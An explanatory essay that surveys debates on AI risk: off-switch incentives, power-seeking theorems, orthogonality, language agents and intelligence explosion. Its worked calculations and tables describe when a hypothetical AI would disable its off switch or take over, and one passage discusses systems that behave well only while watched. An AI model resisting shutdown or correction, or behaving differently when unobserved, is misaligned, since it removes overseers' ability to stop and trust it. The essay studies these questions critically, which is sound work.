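If safeguards failed, LeCun expected people to use force. He said even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a vastly more intelligent person. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the dangerous one. He argued that with similar computing resources it would win "every time", because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio understood Russell to be objecting that such defenders would carry weapons and might have bad objectives themselves. LeCun thought of them as a police force with authority only over other AI systems.

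Zador questioned whether attacking people would really be the robot's best plan. An ordinary robot would run a serious risk, because humans might retaliate. An all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the world he had described, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

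Zador is right that the toy world leaves out the downsides of resisting, and that killing people is only one way to resist. But a robot protected by his force field would be a runaway AI even if nobody got hurt, since people could no longer stop or correct it.

By the end, they agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where brilliant engineers chose moronic objectives. He accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people "somehow" could not modify. Russell wanted to stop building systems around fixed objectives. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9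 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

They therefore disagreed mainly about premise 5 of the worried argument, that people would fail to correct a dangerous system in time. Instrumental convergence also offers an explanation for LeCun's "somehow". A machine that would make fewer paperclips after an update has a reason to prevent the update.

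### When it pays to disable the switch

The strength of that reason depends on the chance of a shutdown and the number of clips at stake. Suppose a machine will make 1,000,000 clips if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that people will switch it off after 500,000. If it does nothing about this, it can expect to make 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 950,000 clips. If it disables the switch, it will make 1,000 fewer clips than in an uninterrupted run, or 999,000. That is 49,000 more on average than if it does nothing, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though its objective mentions neither switches nor survival.

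This assumes the attempt is certain to work. Suppose instead that it might fail, and that people would then scrap the machine before it made any clips. If p is the probability of success, trying yields an average of 999,000 × p clips. That is more than the 950,000 expected from leaving the switch alone only when p is above about 95 percent, so a machine with a 90 percent chance of success would make more clips on average by not trying.

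The threshold changes with the probability that people will use the switch:

| Chance that people switch it off halfway | Clips expected if it leaves the switch alone | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 999,000 | 100% |
| 10% | 950,000 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 750,000 | 75.1% |
| 100% | 500,000 | 50.1% |

If people hardly ever use the switch, disabling it is not worth 1,000 clips even when success is guaranteed. If they are certain to use it, the machine should try to disable it even with a roughly even chance of success. The machine therefore has an incentive to disable the switch, but whether it acts on that incentive depends on what it can do and what it expects people to do. A weak machine and a strong one could have the same objective and only the strong one would resist, so the weak one's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the strong one would behave.

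LeCun argued in the exchange that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. For a pure optimiser, an instrumental goal has no fixed strength of its own. In this example, the goal is worth 49,000 clips if there is a 10 percent chance that people will use the switch, and 499,000 if they are certain to use it.

The safeguards he proposed could work in this example. If the objective counted disabling the switch as a loss of 50,000 clips, the machine would leave the switch alone at a 10 percent risk of shutdown, but would disable it if shutdown were certain. The designers could choose a much larger penalty, but it would cover only the forms of resistance they had thought of. Omohundro suggested, for example, that a system might protect itself by making copies in distant places, which would leave the switch working. Some researchers have therefore tried to design systems that do not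 resist being switched off.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the Facebook exchange on his website, TurnTrout, and wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best policy, or that a machine would learn to seek it, given what people believe about its possible objectives.

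In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a mathematical theory of the first part of this question. Their model, a standard one called a Markov decision process, has a finite list of states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The agent's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

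They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they calculate the most reward that an agent could earn from there under each goal, V\*(s, γ), and subtract the reward for already being there, R(s). They then average over the possible goals and rescale:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only get the "off" state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either can pick the better one, and the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. These averages are the agent's levels of power in the two situations.

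The main argument relies on symmetry. Imagine a robot that can end up in one of four places: switched off, in the only spot in a small room, or in either of two spots in a large room. Once it enters a room or shuts down, it cannot go back. The four places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The robot maximises only its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward is highest.

Being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. It prefers the large room in 12 of those and the small room in 6. Any order in which being off is best can be turned into one in which another place is best by swapping their rewards. Goals that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber goals that favour staying on.

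Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. If one part of the environment contains a copy of everything available in another part, then under certain conditions going to the larger part is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency grows stronger as the number of such copies increases. In a small environment much like the robot's, they raised the guaranteed share from half to three-quarters. They suggested that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

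This is a good answer to the charge that people expect machines to avoid shutdown only because they picture them as human. The model gives the agent no survival instinct. Under most goals, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes and the agent cannot leave it.

But the proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the theory to learned policies but made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking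 policies would disempower other agents.

### Why counting goals is not enough

The theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who supports work on AI safety, used aeroplane windows to illustrate this problem in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. If an aeroplane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, there are more than a million trillion trillion combinations, and only one has them all shut. It would be a mistake to predict from this that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. Predicting what people will build requires looking at how they choose among the possible designs.

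Turner and colleagues themselves noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. It is also much harder for an engineer to see what goal a trained system has than to see an open window. The comparison shows that counting designs is a poor way to predict the outcome, but developers could still choose badly.

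The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In his example, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but this does not mean that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is still no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning make some values far more probable than others. He thinks training could do the same for a machine.

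He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. In the robot example, splitting "off" into nine such states would give twelve possible destinations. A Dreamland state would then rank first in three-quarters of the orders, which reverses the original result.

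Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger would have an easy solution. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are really the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting method the original result depends on.

The second reply is clearly right about a paperclip maximiser, which would avoid all nine states because it would make no clips in any of them. This helps the worried side in one way, because it explains, without any counting, why the machine would resist shutdown. But the explanation assumes that the machine cares about clips, so it cannot show that most machines will have goals of that kind.

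Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to examine what follows if an agent's desires really are random. Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open. Southan, Ward and Semler contest the bias towards keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

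Gallow's findings give only limited support to the conclusion that these biases would lead an agent to take control. As Thorstad explains, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also want to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible. But people with access to an off switch are a source of uncertainty, so an agent that prefers to leave less to chance has some reason to restrain them. We can't tell from a bias alone whether that reason would outweigh the others.

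### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad thinks that the argument for existential risk from AI often slides between three claims of very different strength. The first, that power would help an agent achieve many goals, is easy to show. The second, that agents will pursue power, is harder to show, and the third, that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, is much harder. He needs money for many of his own goals and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

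The theorems don't show why a machine would want to harm anyone, which is a serious gap. At most they show that certain agents would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, and an agent could do both while pursuing a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Thorstad adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown is mainly relevant once a machine is already doing harm, because people might then be unable to just switch it off, but the tendency doesn't explain why the machine was doing harm.

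These objections don't undermine the shutdown calculation, because it starts from a known goal and does not count possible ones. If a machine has an unfinished task and a good enough chance of disabling the switch, and cares about little else, it has a reason to disable the switch. This answers Pinker's question about why a machine would want to remove its safeguards, but leaves open how many real machines will meet these conditions. Thorstad's bank example bears on the condition that the machine cares about little else. He leaves the bank alone because of his other values, so a machine would need other values strong enough to make it leave the switch alone.

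Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably have some undesirable goals. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would technically be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He suggests that a machine would cause a catastrophe only if it put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or valued some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it could outweigh that concern. He sees no good evidence that training errors will be this large, partly because language models already show considerable moral understanding.

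It is hard to dismiss the possibility that one goal will outweigh everything else when machines keep getting more capable. Suppose a clip-making machine considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing one billion clips. It will leave people alone if taking over would gain it a million clips, but it will take over if it later becomes able to gain a trillion, even though its values have not changed. Developers could avoid this by capping the total value the machine places on clips, say at the equivalent of half a billion. No number of clips would then justify a takeover, provided that training gave the machine that limit.

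## Could a brilliant machine misunderstand its instructions?

Pinker says the paperclip scenario refutes itself. He thinks engineers would test such a machine before giving it control, and he argues that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not wreak havoc by misunderstanding what people had asked it to do.

Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals are both part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them. He thinks only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. A sceptic could add that a machine that took "make people happy" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would presumably misread contracts, warnings and wiring diagrams too, so it would never become powerful enough to carry out its plan.

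### Understanding and caring

The usual reply is that the machine would understand what its programmers meant. A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion, explains Yudkowsky's view of the dopamine case. In that view, the AI would listen to people's protests and fully understand that its programmers had never wanted the dopamine drip. It would carry on because the programmers had not programmed it to want what they wanted.

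Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up this reply in a 2013 essay with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people easily misread the slogan. Bensinger was describing a machine that follows its objective exactly, regardless of what its programmers meant when they wrote it, rather than one that ignores its objective.

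People often understand an intention without sharing it. A successful con man knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, uses the example of contraception. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but learning this does not turn them against contraceptives.

A small calculation shows when understanding the owner's wishes changes what a machine does. Suppose a stationery company's machine can follow an ordinary plan that makes 1 million paperclips or a drastic one that makes 2 million but ruins the town. The owner would approve only of the ordinary plan. The machine guesses this correctly, but its confidence may vary. Its objective might count every clip, or only clips from a plan the owner would approve of.

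| How sure the machine is of the owner's opinion | Choice if every clip counts | Choice if only approved clips count |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Drastic (2,000,000 against 1,000,000) | Drastic (800,000 against 600,000) |
| 99.9% | Drastic (2,000,000 against 1,000,000) | Ordinary (999,000 against 2,000) |

A better understanding of the owner saves the town, as Pinker would expect, if the machine is scored only on paperclips the owner approves. But if every paperclip counts, even a perfect understanding of him makes no difference, because his opinion does not affect the score.

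The better objective is hard to specify. If "approve" means that the owner says yes, the machine could deceive or drug him to get a yes. The objective has to refer to what he would want if the machine did not interfere with his judgment, and nobody knows how to write that down precisely.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) shows how much such an objective has to contain by imagining the Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes a specified outcome happen. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you tell the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The wish still omits other things you care about, including her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish "smaller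 than an entire human morality" is safe.

Many readers took the essay as a prediction that machines would be bad at understanding people. Yudkowsky denied this in a note he added in 2024. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That complexity affects how much people would have to build into a superintelligence's goals, and he never doubted that a superintelligence could understand human values.

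### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises the claim that understanding does not guarantee good goals. He wrote in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon, who quote him in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), take the "almost" to exclude paradoxical cases, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent. They illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which differ greatly in skill but all have the same goal.

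This wording is the weak form of the thesis, under which a brilliant mind with a bizarre goal is merely possible. Under a strong form, such a mind would also be no harder to build than an equally intelligent one with a sensible goal.

The weak form is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency. It is hard to deny without supposing that intelligence forces an agent to have certain goals. Whether the strong form holds depends on how people build machines. If programmers wrote the goal by hand, "count grains of sand" would be much easier to write than "help people flourish". If a machine learns mostly from human writing, it may be harder to give it a lasting goal of counting sand than a fairly ordinary set of human concerns.

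Neither form is a claim about which goals future machines will probably have, because a mind can be possible and easy to build without anyone building it. Premise 2 of the worried argument depends only on the weak form, but MIRI's prediction of extinction also depends on companies' actual methods tending to produce the wrong goals.

### Is Pinker's charge consistent?

Pinker relies on something very like the weak form when he argues against the idea of malicious AI: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If creatures as clever as his shmoos can want to be eaten, it is hard to see why a clever machine could not have the goal of making paperclips.

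He could answer that balancing conflicting goals is a skill, and that a machine that pursued only paperclips would lack it. But a machine can only balance the goals it has. A strong chess program is very good at weighing an attack against the safety of its king, but it gives no weight to whether its opponent is enjoying the game, and becoming better at chess would not change this.

A better defence of Pinker is that he may have in mind a machine whose goal is to do what people tell it. Following an instruction involves working out what the speaker meant, so a machine that kept taking instructions literally would be bad at its task. Pinker is right about that machine, and on this reading his argument is consistent with his separation of goals from intelligence.

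However, the defence assumes that engineers have already given the machine the goal of doing what people mean. The paperclip scenario is about what happens when they have not, either because they wrote down a different goal or because training instilled one. That scenario is internally consistent. Pinker can still say that competent engineers would get the goal right, but that claim needs evidence about how well their methods work.

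### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon make a more careful version of the complaint that the feared machine is both brilliant and stupid. They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

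In the premise about superintelligence, "intelligence" means general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid. For example, banks lend money and rivers have banks, but it doesn't follow that rivers have something that lends money.

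Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. If humans can do this, a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to as well.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger is harder to explain. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go far better than any human, but they deal only with the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to notice that it needs electricity, or that its opponent has weaknesses it could exploit away from the game. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, but the general has to keep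 reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They think that a machine able to widen its view like this could also question its goals. Defenders of the risk argument must explain why the program could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

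They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they might be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the risk case needs only instrumental intelligence, and that nobody has given a clear example of any other kind. The Go program could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, including the ethical ones, without accepting it. An intelligent agent can consider the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to agree. Häggström thinks the program could likewise consider the statement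 "killing all humans has negative utility" and reject it. If the program measures utility only in games won, the statement is false by its standard whenever the killing makes no difference to its results.

A paperclip maximiser could also evaluate whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. But it would still compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each led to, so it would usually keep the goal it had.

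In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across, but offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal because this would lead to more paperclips.

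This seems a good answer to the objection that the line is arbitrary. The machine could know about both power stations and promises, but it acts on whichever knowledge affects its score.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine starts with one fixed standard. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent maximiser could not recognise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, but it does not show whether real machines will have such fixed goals. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular.

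Humans do not seem to have fixed goals of this kind. Häggström thinks this flexibility may mean they are confused about what they want, while Müller and Cannon consider it a mark of intelligence. A trained machine might well have several loosely held aims too, and reflection could then change its behaviour a great deal. But people who reconsider a goal usually judge it by their other values, such as kindness or fairness. A machine that lacked those values could reflect for a very long time without arriving at them. Reflection would lead every intelligent agent to humane goals only if something other than the agent's existing values drew it to them.

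### Would it discover what is right?

Moral realists believe there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these truths as it discovers truths of physics, and abandon its goal of making paperclips.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this more plausible. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any he will have on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts, but he seems irrational, because the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. A realist can say that a mind far cleverer than ours would see that paperclips are equally irrelevant to what is worth pursuing.

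Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not protect anyone. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the agent act on it. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of them. The dispute about motivation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings better moral motivation, and David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom says that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not require it.

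Häggström concedes that if the Tall Order is true, most of his argument about the paperclip maximiser fails. Even then, humanity might not be safe, because that depends on what the moral truth is. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters. A machine that acted on this would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever material produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe goes to pleasure and people keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse it.

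If someone thinks each of the three claims has a 50 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the Tall Order has a 12.5 percent chance of being true. If the moral truth were also certain to protect humans, this would reduce a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to 8.75 percent. A confident realist would reduce the estimate much further. Häggström concludes only that the risk is still above zero, which by itself is a very weak conclusion. He says he does not mean a tiny probability, and on other grounds he estimates the risk at roughly 10 percent for the next hundred years.

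He also describes a middle position that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him. If a machine's goals change as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that they could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order, if true, implies that they could settle in only one place. On the middle position, there might be a limited number of stable goals, some good for people and some not. Designers would then need to start the machine close enough to a good goal, but wouldn't need to specify that goal exactly.

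The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligence would ignore our values, since it would know what we want. But a machine could know what we want without caring about it, just as a con man understands his victims and still cheats them. Her doubt would be more convincing if building intelligent machines tended to give them human values along with human knowledge. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, offer some evidence on whether it does.

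### What language models change

A language model usually responds to what people mean. If someone asks one for help getting an elderly mother out of a burning building, it does not recommend blowing up the gas main. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was good evidence that one part of the problem is easier than MIRI had suggested.

Barnett's claim was about what researchers call value identification, the problem of finding a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people. A machine might understand human values and still be no help with value identification, because it could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers when people ask it, and Barnett judged its answers to be approaching the reliability of an average person's. He expected that developers would soon be able to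 ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate statement of human values.

Some of the historical evidence supports him. In a 2017 talk, Soares called Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was everything Mickey's objective had left out. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early.

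Bensinger's original argument depended partly on timing. Programmers would have to write the machine's goal while neither they nor the machine fully understood human values. By the time the machine was intelligent enough to understand those values, it would already be following the flawed goal. Language models understand a great deal about human values now, while people can still change how the models are trained. One reviewer of Barnett's essay described this as a general change of mind among people who worry about AI. In 2007 they expected that only a superintelligence could produce a usable statement of human values, and that it would kill everyone before doing so.

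This does not fully solve value identification, even if Barnett is right about the models. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person but wrongly approves one terrible plan in 10,000. A powerful optimiser that searched through a million terrible plans would find about 100 that the model approves, and might choose one of them because it scores well on everything else. People can reduce the danger by using several independent judges and limiting the search, and checking a plan is often easier than inventing it. Still, a judge that works well for ordinary requests may not be reliable enough when a powerful optimiser is searching for plans that exploit its mistakes.

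### Plain-language goals

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini draw a more optimistic conclusion. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) discusses language agents, which are systems that repeatedly call on a language model to plan and act. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, researchers put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. An agent named Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other residents to vote for him.

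Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with an older robot that researchers tried to train to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the red brick upside down. A language agent could be told to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and its language model would not treat turning a brick over as success. People could also tell the agent not to harm anyone, and could read its plans to check whether they complied.

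They work out what this might mean for an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10 percent if human-level general AI arrives. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities:

- 40 percent that it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power.
- 65 percent that some systems then meet situations that lead them to seek it.
- 40 percent that this grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
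- 95 percent that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely and the second moderately less likely. If this means dividing the probabilities of the first and third by ten and halving the second, the total falls to about 0.05 percent. If it means halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter, the total is about 1.9 percent. These results differ by a factor of nearly forty, so the calculation mostly shows how much the total depends on the meaning of "very substantially", though even the smaller reduction would be good news.

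Their argument relies on the stored sentences actually guiding the system. They consider the worry that a future language model might develop its own goals and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served those goals. They reply that the model would not know its answers were controlling an agent, that its internal settings would not change while it ran, and that any long-term scheme would have to appear in the agent's readable memory.

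These are useful protections, but developers can remove them without meaning to. If they train the model itself to act as an agent, it has many chances to learn that its answers have effects. Training could also reward plans that look good to the people reading them. A commenter on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum asked about the security of the underlying model, and noted that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed costly protections for a similar design. The commenter also asked how the world would get from safe language agents to lasting safety, since somebody could still build another kind of system.

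### Making a system care

MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". MIRI's 2017 agenda supports his memory. In it, MIRI said that a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals would not be sufficient, because someone must also build it to pursue them. But MIRI also said there that writing out those intentions in full was implausible if not impossible, which supports Barnett's view that MIRI thought both parts were hard.

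A year after his essay, Barnett restated his claim in a way that challenges this answer. He said that language models not only understand what their users intend but usually do it. Anyone who insists that the models do not care then has to explain what caring would add to this behaviour. It cannot be an inner feeling, since the paperclip maximiser does not need feelings to be dangerous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly say that their argument holds even if language agents only behave as though they had beliefs and desires.

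Whether a system cares about people would show in unusual situations. An employee who is honest on principle behaves the same as one who is honest because the manager is watching, until the manager leaves. Likewise, a system that helps people because training gave it that goal and one that helps because helpful answers scored well could answer every ordinary request identically, but act differently once they had the power to ignore people. Ordinary good behaviour is evidence that a system does have the goal of helping, since a system with wildly inhuman goals would have to hide them consistently. It is weaker evidence about how the system would act in situations unlike any in training, which experiments that put models in strange situations test more directly.

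Developers may not need a system to share all of humanity's values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the most important motives are those that make a system reject options for going rogue. A person can refuse to rob a bank without working out how the robbery would affect the world, and a machine with an otherwise alien outlook might likewise refuse to disable its off switch. Such motives are a much smaller requirement than the entire human morality that Yudkowsky thought a safe wish must contain.

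The refusal would have to be very reliable, though. Suppose a system gets 10,000 opportunities to go rogue and independently refuses each one with 99.99 percent probability. The chance that it refuses them all is only about 37 percent. At 99.9999 percent, the chance is about 99 percent. A weak system that went rogue could do little damage, and people might stop it, so the reliability developers need depends on how much power the system would have.

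## Can intelligence run away, and does it bring power?

Premise 1 of the worried argument combines two claims, that people may build machines far more capable than themselves and that such machines may gain great power. A machine could become brilliant but remain powerless, or gain a dangerous amount of power without improving itself. In the popular version of the story, an AI system improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than anyone, and after that no one can control it.

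### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that people would never need to invent anything else.

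He did not mean this as a reason to stop, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". By his definition, the machine could design a better one, but the improvements might not keep coming at the same rate, because the second design might be much harder to improve than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something else it needs.

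### When gains lead to further gains

Suppose a number measures an AI system's capability, and each version of the system helps to build the next. The first improvement adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of that number, which raises the number itself by about 10.5 percent. If each later increase in the logarithm is 0.8 times the one before, the increases are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, and their sum approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The system never becomes more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as capable as it was at the start. If each increase is instead 1.1 times the one before, capability grows without limit.

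| Rounds of improvement | Capability if each gain is 0.8 times the last | Capability if all gains are equal | Capability if each gain is 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 7.4 | 307 |
| 30 | 1.65 | 20 | about 14 million |

After three rounds it would be hard to tell the columns apart, especially with the rough measures of capability that researchers have. After 30 rounds, one system has improved by about two-thirds, while another has far surpassed humans. So we can tell little from the early stages of self-improvement about where it will end.

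The table doesn't show how long each round takes. If a round takes a month, 30 rounds take two and a half years. If every round has to wait two years for a new chip factory, 30 rounds take 60 years, and even a process with no limit would look like ordinary technological progress to the people living through it.

### Why the gains might shrink

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on assumptions about growth that their defenders have not adequately supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A *Summary* of his paper mentions drug and agricultural research, where extra spending has brought rapidly diminishing returns. Similarly, computer chip manufacturers kept doubling the capacity of their chips every couple of years only by putting far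 more money and people into research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

This is good evidence that gains tend to shrink when the research effort stays the same. But in Good's loop each success also adds to the supply of researchers, which better chips did not do, at least not in the way that better AI systems might. Thorstad's evidence therefore makes it unreasonable to take an explosion for granted, but it cannot rule one out. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

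François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, has a different objection. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves but says this does not usually lead to an explosion, because "no system exists in isolation". When one part gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* lists Chollet's supporting claims that a brain is only one piece of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that at present our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do.

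A second small model shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose AI cannot speed up 30 percent of the work of AI research, perhaps because that part is waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the other 70 percent ten times as fast, research takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI does the 70 percent instantly, research still takes 0.3 of the original time, so it can never go more than about 3.3 times as fast.

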